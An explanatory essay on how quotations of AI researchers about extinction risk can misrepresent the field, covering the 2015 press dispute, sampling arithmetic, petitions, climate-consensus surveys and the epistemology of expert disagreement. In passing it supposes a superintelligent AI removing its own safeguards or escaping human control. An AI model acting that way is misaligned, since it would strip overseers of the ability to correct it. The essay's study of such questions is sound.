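# Selective quotation of AI researchers on AI risk and the views of the wider field

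## The objection and the 2015 dispute behind it

Writers who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often quote AI researchers who share their worry. A warning from someone who builds the technology is harder to dismiss than one from a physicist or a businessman. Critics object that these researchers are few and atypical, and that a reader who keeps seeing the same names will form a false picture of the field. The worry is about AI risk, which here means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It excludes other harms, such as job losses and market crashes set off by trading software, which a researcher may fear without fearing extinction.

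The alleged fault is selective quotation, which means choosing which people or passages to quote based on whether they support a conclusion. A collection of quotations can mislead in this way even if every quotation is accurate.

The objection is that the writer has found a handful of like-minded theorists, trimmed their remarks until they sound alarmed, and let readers assume that AI researchers in general talk this way. This objection has four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

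1. The commentary quotes only a few researchers, and most of them are theorists, people who study intelligence in the abstract more than they build working systems. The test is to compare their careers and publications with those of their colleagues.
2. The excerpts misstate what these researchers think. The full texts behind the excerpts bear on this, as do the speakers' later statements.
3. Most of the field thinks otherwise. Surveys of researchers from 2012 to 2026 are the main evidence. The open letters and public warnings of 2023 to 2026 are weaker evidence, since signatories choose themselves.
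4. Readers come to believe that the quoted views are typical. This is the hardest premise to test, because it concerns what goes on in readers' heads. What writers claim on the strength of their quotations, and how other people repeat those claims, gives some indication.

The objection depends most on the premise that the wider field thinks otherwise. If most researchers do share the worry, a writer who quotes three worried theorists has used a poor method but still left readers with roughly the right impression. "Thinks otherwise" is also the vaguest phrase in the argument. It covers researchers who disagree with someone who expects catastrophe but have very different views themselves, such as one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and one who calls the idea science fiction.

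### The press finds unworried researchers

The dispute arose in the first half of 2015, when the complaint about selective quotation ran in the opposite direction. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had publicly warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. None of them was an AI researcher, so journalists asked some AI researchers for their views.

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) appeared days after Gates had voiced his concern in a Reddit question session. The writer interviewed Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the co-founders of the AI startup Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. LeCun and Bengio were pioneers of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The writer claimed to have chosen these people for their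 research rather than for opinions they had already published, and concluded that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. In March the magazine ran a print story, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, which again featured George, LeCun and Bengio. This time it concluded that, of the people who work in AI, "few are particularly worried". Bengio did worry that fear-mongering might drive away students and investors and even make researchers a target for violence.

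Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, told the news site Fusion that he saw no "realistic path" from AI work at the time to the disasters Musk and Hawking had in mind. The interview is now on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Sherman (2015) covered the same theme for *Fortune* in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*.

In May 2015, Ramez Naam, a former Microsoft manager, published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Naam answered the question with four quotations. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy. Michael Littman of Brown University took near-term dangers to power grids and markets seriously but called the fear of computers turning on people unrealistic. LeCun said that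 most people who ask how a superintelligence might remove its own safeguards are not AI researchers. Ng said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience, which is a different question from loss of control. Naam added the commercial argument that nobody wants a car with its own opinions. The post quoted no worried researchers.

### Alexander's counter-list

The blogger Scott Alexander replied on 22 May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex. He complained that Naam had used the same "cherry-picked" researchers as the earlier stories without mentioning that anyone in the field disagreed. He was half right about the names, since LeCun and Ng had appeared in the earlier stories, but neither *Popular Science* piece quotes Etzioni or Littman. Alexander then gave his own list of twelve people.

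| Person | Position | Gist of what Alexander cited |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley, co-author of the classic AI textbook | Capable machines with the wrong values could end the species |
| David McAllester | Professor at the Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | Self-improving machines are inevitable and dangerous, though early ones will be safe to experiment on |
| Hans Moravec | Former robotics professor, Carnegie Mellon | Machines will surpass people by 2050 and are humanity's rightful heirs |
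| Shane Legg | Co-founder of the AI company DeepMind | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s, after which the risks become practical |
| Steve Omohundro | Former professor at Illinois, head of a think-tank | Advanced AI will show basic drives that designers must understand |
| Murray Shanahan | Professor of cognitive robotics, Imperial College London | Superintelligence is both an existential threat and an opportunity |
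| Marcus Hutter | Professor at the Australian National University | A technological explosion may come this century, and individual lives may lose value |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Professor at Lugano | An intelligence explosion within decades if trends hold; Russell's concerns seem reasonable |
| Richard Sutton | Professor at Alberta, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning | Human-level AI will not stay under human control, so society should prepare |
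| Andrew Davison | Professor of robot vision, Imperial College London | Superhuman AI perhaps within 20 to 30 years; not very optimistic |
| Alan Turing | Founder of the theory of computing | Machines will at some stage take control |
| I. J. Good | Turing's wartime colleague | The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make |

Unlike Naam, Alexander published his criteria for including a researcher. Each had to be either a full professor at a good school with many highly cited papers or a very well respected scientist with a good record at a big company. Each also had to work in AI and machine learning and have made "multiple strong statements" supporting the idea of a near-term singularity (the point at which machine progress outpaces human understanding), of extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or of both. Alexander invited readers to propose corrections.

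Because the rule about strong statements admitted anyone who believed in a singularity, the list mixes people who feared the outcome with people who merely expected it, and Moravec looked forward to it. More importantly, the rule selected researchers by their opinions, so no unworried or undecided researcher could have got onto the list, however many there were. This is selective quotation by the definition above, although the rule was stated openly.

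Whether that is a fault depends on what the list is for. It might be meant to support an existence claim, that some serious researchers hold a view, or a prevalence claim, that a certain share of researchers hold it. Russell alone would nearly be enough for an existence claim. But the list is almost no evidence of prevalence, because in an imaginary field of 5,000 people, a diligent searcher could produce the same twelve names whether those twelve were the only believers (0.24 percent of the field) or 90 percent of the field agreed with them.

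Alexander made claims of both kinds. His list supported an existence claim, that some real experts are worried about AI risk. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that doubters had first said only internet cranks believed in AI risk, and then, once Gates and Hawking had spoken, that no real expert did. His twelve names, a "counter-list" to Naam's four, are enough to refute that second assertion.

Alexander also claimed that the two camps barely disagreed about what to do. Sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and Alexander agreed with both points. In Alexander's view, both sides wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work and nobody to panic. To support this, Alexander could quote LeCun, who thought precautions were worth designing even against a very unlikely and distant danger, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who thought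 even a small chance justified some effort.

But people can agree on a modest precaution while disagreeing about the danger. The Week's *Bill Gates* also quotes Horvitz from the same period on the prospect of losing control of AI, saying "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." His two statements are compatible, but they show that near-agreement on funding a little research is poor evidence of near-agreement on AI risk. Alexander himself allowed for serious differences over how quickly to act, which he traced to the possibility of a "hard takeoff", an AI improving so fast that events escape control. He also wrote that he saw less evidence than he would like that most researchers with opinions on the subject understood that possibility. This admission makes it harder to use the list as a guide to the field's opinion.

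The third claim, about prevalence, rested on a 2014 poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Alexander inferred from it that most AI researchers saw a good chance of the problem arriving within a generation or two. He warned that people who take human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to respond. His inference also went beyond the figures he cited, which concerned when human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive. He added the step from "it will arrive" to "we will have to worry about it" himself.

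### What the commenters objected to

The article drew 517 comments, which contain most of the later debate in rough form. One commenter, Harald K, argued that people who are optimistic about something like AI are more likely to enter the field, and compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who keep believing in microbes on Mars. Alexander replied that people can't dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that leaves no one to trust. Another commenter answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. Harald K's point seems sound, and it applies to surveys as much as to lists. But it mainly concerns whether researchers think powerful AI is feasible. Someone who enters a field out of enthusiasm for it may be less inclined than others to think it will end badly.

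César Bandoja, a PhD student in the field, made an early form of the charge about theorists. Bandoja wrote that most people in AI could describe in detail what Ng and LeCun were known for, whereas the "Hutter/Legg branch of the family tree" was "really more philosophy than science". Carl Shulman objected that DeepMind, Legg's company, had a strong reputation for concrete progress. Bandoja agreed and explained that the remark was aimed at work like AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. When Alexander brought up Russell and Sutton, a commenter signing as "C" conceded both and accepted Russell as an existence proof, but maintained that drawing up such lists "is itself fraught". In this form, the charge applies to two of the twelve names.

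Others in the Slate Star Codex thread defended the journalists. One anonymous commenter argued that LeCun and Ng were the leading names in the most promising branch of AI, so quoting them showed a small and perhaps biased sample, not an intent to mislead. This seems fair for *Popular Science*. If its writer did choose people by research record, the mistake was to conclude from three machine learning researchers that "few" in all of AI were worried, which is different from cherry-picking. Naam didn't say how he made his selection, so it can't be checked against a rule.

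Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI, thought the list would be more persuasive if Alexander kept only researchers about as well known as Ng and LeCun, and believed the shorter list would still be compelling. Steinhardt also roughly estimated that 5 of about 70 students at his own institution cared about risks from AI in some form. This was one person's guess about one institution, but unlike the competing lists, it included the total number of people considered.

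The sharpest exchange was about what "taking AI risk seriously" means. A commenter called vV_Vv argued that most researchers would agree that very capable AI could be hard to control, but did not share the AI risk movement's more specific beliefs about urgency, speed and method. Alexander replied that Russell advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit at the centre of that movement, and that Legg's dissertation had praised it. vV_Vv noted that the original claim was about "most" researchers. Alexander's two examples could show only that some researchers shared the movement's beliefs.

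A commenter who worked on AI and signed as "irrational" likened the list to one of biologists who reject evolution, but granted that worry about AI was less marginal than that. The commenter feared that readers told "most researchers think AI is possible" would conclude that leading researchers considered an AI apocalypse likely. When told that Alexander had also cited a survey, "irrational" replied that it covered only whether human-level AI might come, not whether anyone should worry now. In the best defence of the article, a commenter called Peter argued that citing eminent researchers is an appeal to authority if the question is whether AI risk is real, but that it answers the question of whether any real expert takes the risk seriously.

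### From quotations to surveys

Two days later, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) misread the article in the way "irrational" had feared, though only mildly. Krakovna recommended the article on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. She called it a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions and concluded that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad" and that research into potential risks is good. The article was not comprehensive, because its list admitted only one side, even though it discussed LeCun and Horvitz afterwards. But Krakovna reprinted Alexander's criteria in full, so an attentive reader could see how he had chosen the names, and the agreement she reported was about hype and research, not the likelihood of extinction. *Popular Science* had generalized further from a few quotations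 to the whole field, in the opposite direction.

The participants soon looked for better evidence. In 2016 Etzioni, one of Naam's four, polled AI researchers to rebut Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the book was influential because of its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni's poll did not address. By June 2017 Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, was also using survey data to examine what AI researchers believed about superintelligence.

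That same month, Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, explained why quotations had not been enough. A good collection of them can establish that worry about AI is no longer a fringe view, but readers cannot infer the distribution of opinion from it unless they know how many researchers there are in total, how prominent they are, and which views are more likely to be published. Grace had answers from 355 machine learning researchers to add to the quotations.

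## How to tell whether cited statements represent a field

A simple calculation illustrates Grace's warning about unknown totals. In a field of 20,000 researchers, a view held by only 0.1 percent still has 20 supporters. With enough searching, someone could find twelve of them to quote and leave out the eight least impressive. As in the imaginary field of 5,000, the list could look much the same if most researchers held that view.

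Drawing names at random is very different. Suppose someone draws twelve names at random from all 20,000, and all twelve people hold the view. If half the field holds it, the chance of this result is one half to the twelfth power, or about 2 in 10,000. If 5 percent of the field holds it, the chance is about 2 in 10 quadrillion. The result is a trillion times likelier in the first case than in the second, so anyone who saw it should conclude that the view is very common.

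The general rule for selected evidence is to ask how likely the same list would be if the view were rare. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, puts this as a multiplication:

odds that the view is common, after seeing the list = odds before × (chance of the list if the view is common ÷ chance of the list if it is rare)

If twelve researchers are drawn at random from a field, all twelve are a trillion times more likely to hold a view if half the field holds it than if 5 percent does. But someone who searches for twelve researchers with that view is about as likely to find them in either case, so the resulting list barely changes the odds that the view is common. It shows only that at least twelve people hold the view, which is 0.06 percent of a field of 20,000.

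A list compiled by searching for believers can be more useful if readers know how many people the compiler considered and how eminent the believers are. Twelve believers would be far more impressive out of fifteen people approached than out of 3,000, but compilers rarely keep count. Eminence matters because very famous researchers are a small group. If 0.1 percent of researchers held the view and eminence made no difference, the chance of finding three or more believers among the 100 most cited researchers would be about 1 in 7,000. Three very famous names can therefore be better evidence than twelve moderately famous ones, which supports Steinhardt's advice to shorten Alexander's list.

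Alexander made a similar argument about news four months after publishing his list. His Slate Star Codex post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with many real stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they are worse than anyone else. He uses Alyssa Vance's term "Chinese robber fallacy" for using a general problem to attack one group. If one in a thousand of a billion Chinese people is a robber, a hostile writer has a million true examples to choose from, but even reciting all of them would prove nothing about Chinese people.

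Alexander's remedy was to find the denominator. He asked readers whether they knew even roughly how many police officers the United States has, since without that number no quantity of stories about police brutality can show how common it is. The same essay cites a 2015 poll in which 58 percent of likely US voters believed there was a "war on police", in a year that was on track to be one of the safest for officers since 1887. This loosely supports the premise that people take what they often read about to be typical, but the poll did not test whether news coverage had caused the belief.

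### Fixed groups, silence and shared teachers

A sampling frame is the list of people from which a writer or pollster chooses whom to quote or ask. The 20,000 names in the hat are one example. Alexander's sampling frame was, in effect, everyone he or his readers could think of, except those who disagreed.

Quotations show how common a view is within a group when the writer fixes the group in advance, such as all the winners of a certain prize or the 100 most cited researchers, and accounts for every member. Suppose a writer looks up those 100 researchers and finds that 40 have expressed worry about AI risk, 15 have dismissed it and 45 have never spoken about it. Readers then know that between 40 and 85 percent of the group are worried. The range is wide, but it describes a definite population, and the writer can't leave out the 15 who dismissed the risk. It doesn't directly measure opinion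 among the other 19,900 researchers, who may well differ from the famous ones.

*Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, compiled by the research group AI Impacts, collects statements by nine people. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. By early 2024 Hinton had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent. Bengio had signed a letter calling for a pause in training very large AI systems, and LeCun thought others had "ridiculously overblown" the problem of aligning AI with human aims. Two of the three winners were therefore worried, though this is a very small group. AI Impacts warns readers to expect "strong selection bias" across the whole page, in both the people and the words quoted.

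It matters a good deal whether the writer chose the prize before knowing the winners' views. If 20 percent of a field holds a view, the chance that at least two of three prizewinners hold it is about 10 percent. A writer who can pick from seven such prizes has a better than even chance of finding one where at least two winners hold the view. So agreement between two of the three 2018 Turing Award winners is much weaker evidence if the writer chose that award after learning their views. The three also won for work on the same branch of AI.

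Researchers who have taken no public position make it hard to sum up a field's views in a single number. If 300 of 20,000 researchers have signed a warning, 100 have signed a statement rejecting it, and 19,600 have signed neither, a writer can say that 75 percent of those who took a side were worried. A critic can say that 98.5 percent of the field did not sign the warning. Both statements are true, but the share of the field that is worried could be anywhere from 1.5 to 99.5 percent. Researchers may be silent because they disagree, because their employer forbids public statements, because nobody asked them, because they dislike petitions, or because they have never thought about the matter, so counting their silence as assent or dissent is a guess.

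Quotations are also less informative when the people quoted trained or work together, because a reader who has heard from one can partly guess what the next will say. Colleagues read the same papers, argue with each other and sometimes choose each other for their opinions. On Alexander's list, Legg had written his doctoral thesis under Hutter, at the institute in Lugano where Schmidhuber was a director, and Good had worked with Turing. Two of the four people Popular Science interviewed had founded the same company.

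Survey statisticians use a formula to account for similarity within groups. If a sample of n people comes in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike members of a group are (0 if no more alike than strangers, 1 if identical), the sample gives about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) people drawn separately. With ρ at 0.5, twelve people in three groups of four give about as much information as five drawn separately. The formula assumes that the groups were drawn at random, so it can't correct a list whose compiler chose them for their opinions.

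### Petitions and Project Steve

Other sciences have long dealt with lists of dissenters. In 1998 the small, private Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine began circulating the Oregon Petition. Signers urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and denied that there was convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic warming. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

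The number of signatures is less impressive given how many people were eligible to sign. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject qualified, and the subjects included medicine and engineering. More than ten million Americans have such a degree, so the signatories were about 0.3 percent of the pool. By the organisers' own breakdown, only 39 of them were climatologists. But the 0.3 percent doesn't measure how many American science graduates doubted dangerous warming. Most of the ten million probably never saw the petition, so neither its critics nor its organisers could count them as being on their side.

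"A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" had the same weakness, and its wording was also too broad. The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, launched the statement in 2001 with about 100 signatories and had more than 1,000 by 2019. They said they were sceptical that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life, and called for careful examination of the evidence. Someone who accepts that all living things share ancestors could agree with that, as could a biologist who thinks that other processes, such as random drift in gene frequencies, played a large part in evolution. The list therefore did not show how many scientists rejected evolution, or even that all the signatories did.

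The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, replied to the Discovery Institute's list in 2003 with Project Steve, a parody named in honour of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. It is a statement supporting evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban, may sign. About 1 percent of Americans have one of these names. More than 1,400 scientists have signed, which is more than have signed the Discovery Institute's list.

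Restricting Project Steve to scientists named Steve shrinks the pool about a hundredfold without favouring either side, because a scientist's first name has nothing to do with their view of evolution. Readers can multiply the number of signatures by a hundred to get something like 140,000 potential signatories. This estimate is rough because Steve is mostly a man's name and is more common in some generations than in others. The signatories also volunteered, and no one counted the Steves who declined. Project Steve was never presented as a poll, but it shows how large the pool behind a list can be.

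### How researchers measured the climate consensus

Petitions on climate led researchers to look for better measures of scientific opinion, the most direct of which was surveying scientists. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a two-minute online survey and published the results in 2009. They drew their sample from a directory of geoscience faculty and of researchers at state geological surveys and federal laboratories, and 3,146 (30.7 percent) responded. Ninety percent of respondents said that temperatures had generally risen since before 1800, and 82 percent said that human activity was a significant contributing factor.

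Agreement rose with expertise. The question about human activity got a yes from 47 percent of economic geologists and 64 percent of meteorologists. In the most specialised group, who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change, 75 of 77 (97.4 percent) said yes.

One of the famous "97 percent" figures on climate change comes from the answers of 77 specialists. Even if they had been a random sample of such specialists, the usual margin of error would run from about 91 to 99 percent, which is still near-unanimity. But a respondent could agree that human activity is a "significant contributing factor" while thinking that natural causes did more, or that the warming would be harmless.

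Other researchers counted papers instead of people. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, examined 928 abstracts (summaries of scientific papers) published between 1993 and 2003 that a database returned for "global climate change". In 2004 she reported that 75 percent accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that human activity was affecting the climate. The other 25 percent dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, so none disagreed. Benny Peiser, a critic, repeated the search and reported 34 papers that rejected or doubted the consensus. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, reports that Peiser later withdrew the criticism. The site is a party to the dispute, since its volunteers later did the largest study of this type.

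For that study, published in 2013, John Cook and colleagues collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". Twenty-four volunteers rated them without seeing the authors' names, with two raters per abstract. The pairs initially disagreed on a third of their endorsement ratings, and settled these by discussion or with a third rater.

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
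|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |
| Rejects | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The 97 percent in this study covers only the abstracts that took a position, and two-thirds took none. To find out whether the full papers took one, Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers. Only 14 percent replied. Of the papers whose abstracts took no position, those who replied classed 53.8 percent as endorsing the consensus in the full text. Counting these abstracts as dissent would therefore have been wrong more than half the time, and counting them as assent would have been wrong nearly half the time.

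The two counts also differ because Oreskes and Cook's raters treated abstracts that did not explicitly state a position differently. For the years Oreskes covered, Cook's raters had 894 abstracts from almost the same search and found that 28 percent endorsed the consensus, compared with her 75 percent. Oreskes had assumed that papers on the effects of climate change, or on ways of limiting it, accepted its human cause, while Cook's raters wanted clearer signs. Neither found any rejections. The absence of dissent is therefore the more robust finding, because the percentage in favour depends heavily on the coding.

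In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), the economist Richard Tol criticized the Cook study on several of these points. He observed that most papers in the raters' sample were about the effects of climate change or about policy. An expert on carbon taxes who mentions human-caused warming in passing isn't providing evidence of its cause. Tol also suspected self-selection, since people who believe that humans are warming the planet are more likely to study the effects. Dropping the word "global" from the search term "global climate change" raised the number of papers from 13,458 to 53,359, so the study had left out three-quarters of a larger literature. After estimating how many ratings were wrong and in which direction, Tol lowered the estimated consensus from 98 to 91 percent.

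Cook (2014) and several co-authors replied that the lower figure came from a mathematical error that had wrongly added about 300 rejecting papers. Their reanalysis gave 97 percent, plus or minus 1. The reply is convincing on this point because the raters had found only 78 rejections among nearly 12,000 abstracts and are unlikely to have missed 300 more.

However, the objection about relevance doesn't depend on the disputed sum, and it has some force. In Tol's breakdown, the consensus was about 99 percent among papers on effects and policy, but 93 to 94 percent among papers on methods and ancient climates. Self-selection would produce such a gap, but this one is far too small to overturn the result. Tol accepted this and had "very little reason to doubt" that the consensus was correct.

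A third approach also used signatures, as the petitions did, but more carefully. For *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) compiled a list of 1,372 researchers who had either signed public statements about climate change or helped write the 2007 scientific assessment by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They sorted the researchers into those convinced and those unconvinced by the evidence for human-caused warming, then compared the two groups' publications. According to The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters, 908 of the researchers had published at least 20 papers on climate. About 97 percent of the leading researchers were convinced, including all but one of the top fifty.

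In answering critics, Anderegg and colleagues conceded that they had measured only researchers who had declared a position, and that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided", because some employers forbid such declarations. They had made one large assumption about people who had signed nothing, by counting all 619 IPCC contributors as convinced. They defended this by noting that 117 of the 619 had also signed a statement on the convinced side, that only one had signed on the other side, and that leaving out IPCC authorship gave similar results. Of the three people who appeared in both groups, two had signed a statement by mistake. Another researcher complained that a statement he signed in 1992 no longer represented his views.

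Anderegg and colleagues' best argument was that studies with different weaknesses agreed. Doran and Kendall Zimmerman had surveyed scientists directly and also found 97 percent agreement. But Anderegg and colleagues described that survey as covering 3,146 members of the American Geophysical Union. Doran and Kendall Zimmerman had actually invited people from a wider directory of Earth scientists, and the 97 percent came from 77 specialists, not all 3,146 respondents.

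### What carries over to AI

Surveying people from a fixed list also works well in AI. Doran and Kendall Zimmerman used a directory, and surveys of AI researchers can use the list of people who publish at major machine learning conferences, although this leaves out engineers and company researchers who seldom publish. Non-response is a problem in both fields.

Dividing the answers by expertise is harder. Climate specialists study what a climate survey asks about, but no group of AI researchers is quite as directly expert in AI risk. People who build large models know a great deal about how they behave today, but that is only part of the knowledge needed to judge whether a much more capable system would escape control. People who study that question often chose it because they were worried, so Tol's point about self-selection applies more strongly to them than to climate researchers. A fair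 survey would report both groups' answers and not call only one group the experts.

A comparison of careers also needs a fair comparison group. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, a study of how often the press mentions each side, compared the publications of 224 contrarians who had published at least one paper with those of the 224 most-cited climate scientists. It found that the scientists had written 3.8 times as many papers. Some of that gap must come from choosing the most successful people on one side only. Comparing worried AI theorists with Turing Award winners would be the same mistake.

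The paper-counting method used in climate studies hardly works for AI risk. A typical AI paper presents a method and reports how well it performed, and nothing in it depends on whether AI might cause human extinction. Even among abstracts on global warming, two-thirds took no position on its cause. The share of AI papers that take no position on extinction would be far larger, and many of the papers that do mention it come from people who study it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI papers state a view on AI risk, and 95 of those express concern. Counting them as the climate studies did would give a 95 percent consensus based on 1 percent of the literature. Counting signatures on open letters about AI has the weaknesses that Anderegg and colleagues acknowledged.

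The questions also differ. Whether temperatures have risen, and whether people contributed, are questions about something that has already happened, so a yes or no answer makes sense. AI risk concerns an event that may never happen, and many researchers would answer with a probability. Someone who says 2 percent and someone who says 60 percent might both agree that "there is a risk of extinction". A single consensus figure would hide that difference, so a useful survey has to show the spread of answers.

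### When experts disagree

Even if a good survey established that 70 percent of AI researchers thought one thing and 30 percent another, it would be unclear what a layperson should believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

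Agreement from other experts looks like the easiest to use, since one need only count. Goldman objects with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. The proof uses the same sort of ratio as the arithmetic of lists. Call the disputed claim H and the first expert X. The weight of X's opinion is

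P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

where P stands for probability. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Suppose X believes 80 percent of true claims of this kind and 20 percent of false ones, so X's opinion has a weight of 4. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same opinion independently, Y's agreement multiplies that weight by 4, to 16. If Y always follows X, Y's agreement multiplies it by 1, so the total stays at 4. The same happens if Y adopts X's opinions 40 percent of the time, whether or not they are true, because 0.4 ÷ 0.4 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If Y agrees with X 90 percent of the time when X is right and 60 percent when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the weight by 1.5, to 6.

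This is a separate question from whether the quoted researchers had the same teachers. A researcher who blindly follows others still belongs to the field and counts as one person in a poll, but their agreement is not further evidence that the opinion is true.

Goldman thinks the number of experts on each side can still be evidence. Scientists have reason to criticise one another, so a novice can usually assume they form their views with some independence, and near-unanimous agreement may well be enough to justify believing them. A narrower majority is weak evidence, because the smaller group may be more reliable or less likely to copy others' views. For example, Goldman argues that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, novices who knew how each group formed its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

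In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady agreed with Goldman that going by the numbers (siding with the view most experts hold) is often a bad idea, but denied that non-independent opinions add no weight. He thought Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and found the examples unconvincing. He ended with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, later argued that dependent opinions can count as extra evidence. Barnett illustrates the argument in *Belief Dependence* with an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a logic problem. His answer adds no evidence if he copies blindly, but if he first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is a sign that she is. Similarly, a doctoral student who weighed up several supervisors and their critics before adopting one supervisor's view of AI risk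 has provided some evidence for that view.

Barnett nevertheless sides with the traditional position and gives a good example. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. Each of the millions is rational and reliable, but Barnett argues that they count as one because any one person's answer is enough to predict all the others.

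Barnett's test seems the most useful one for AI. If a thousand researchers dismiss AI risk because each has heard that people can always switch a machine off, their agreement counts for little more than one argument. The same is true of a thousand who worry because they have all read the same book. To judge how much weight a majority deserves, a reader has to find out how its members formed their opinion, and quotations seldom show that.

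The other kinds of evidence have limits too. Goldman notes that novices often can't judge the technical premises of an argument, though they may notice when only one side answers every objection. Interests are easier to check. In a study of published research on new cancer drugs, 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The interests of AI companies' employees could bias them in either direction, because talk of extinction may invite regulation but also makes the product sound powerful.

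Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best guide to which experts to trust. Predicting an eclipse takes expertise, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain year can be checked in the same way, but a forecast of human extinction can't, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. A researcher with a good record on capabilities may still misjudge the danger. Some philosophers are more pessimistic than Goldman, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on his problem altogether.

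### Checks for a set of quotations

The order of these checks matters, because failing an early one can make the later ones pointless. The checks apply equally whether a writer quotes worried or unworried researchers.

1. **Which claim is the writer making?** Words such as "most", "few" and "researchers think" signal a prevalence claim, and the remaining checks are mainly for those.
2. **Which population is the claim about?** Machine learning researchers, all computer scientists and employees of AI companies are different groups, and quotations from one may not describe another.
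3. **How did the writer find these people?** A random draw or a complete, fixed group is good evidence of prevalence. A search for people who hold the view is not, however long it went on.
4. **Who was left out?** This means opponents, people who never spoke, and people who received an invitation and did not reply. If the writer gives no total, readers can still ask how large it might be.
5. **What were they asked?** Ng's remark about sentience was not an answer about AI risk, and a signature on a statement covers only what the statement says.
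6. **When did they say it?** In a book published in 2018, as AI Impacts records, Bengio called scenarios of runaway superintelligence "not realistic". By May 2023 he was telling the Financial Times that if experts disagree about whether AI could be dangerous, "we must act to protect ourselves". Someone who quoted only the older remark in 2024 would have had Bengio's exact words and the wrong idea of his opinion.

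## Whether the quotations are faithful to the people quoted

A writer can quote twelve people accurately and still give a false picture of their field. An overall picture can also be accurate even though it misreports individuals. If a pollster interviews 100 randomly chosen researchers and mistakenly records ten worried ones as unworried and ten unworried ones as worried, the totals are still right, but twenty people's views are misreported. The premise that the excerpts misstate researchers' views therefore needs its own test, which is to compare each excerpt with the rest of what the person said.

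A quotation can be unfaithful in four ways. The writer may cut words that qualified the statement. The writer may present a paraphrase, or a publisher's blurb, as the person's own view. The writer may use a statement on one question, such as when human-level AI will arrive, to answer another, such as whether it will be dangerous. Or the writer may present an old statement as the person's current view.

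Quoting out of context means using a person's real words in a way that misrepresents what the person meant. Cutting a qualification, presenting an answer as a reply to a different question, and hiding the date can all do this. A bad paraphrase is a different fault because it doesn't present the person's own words.

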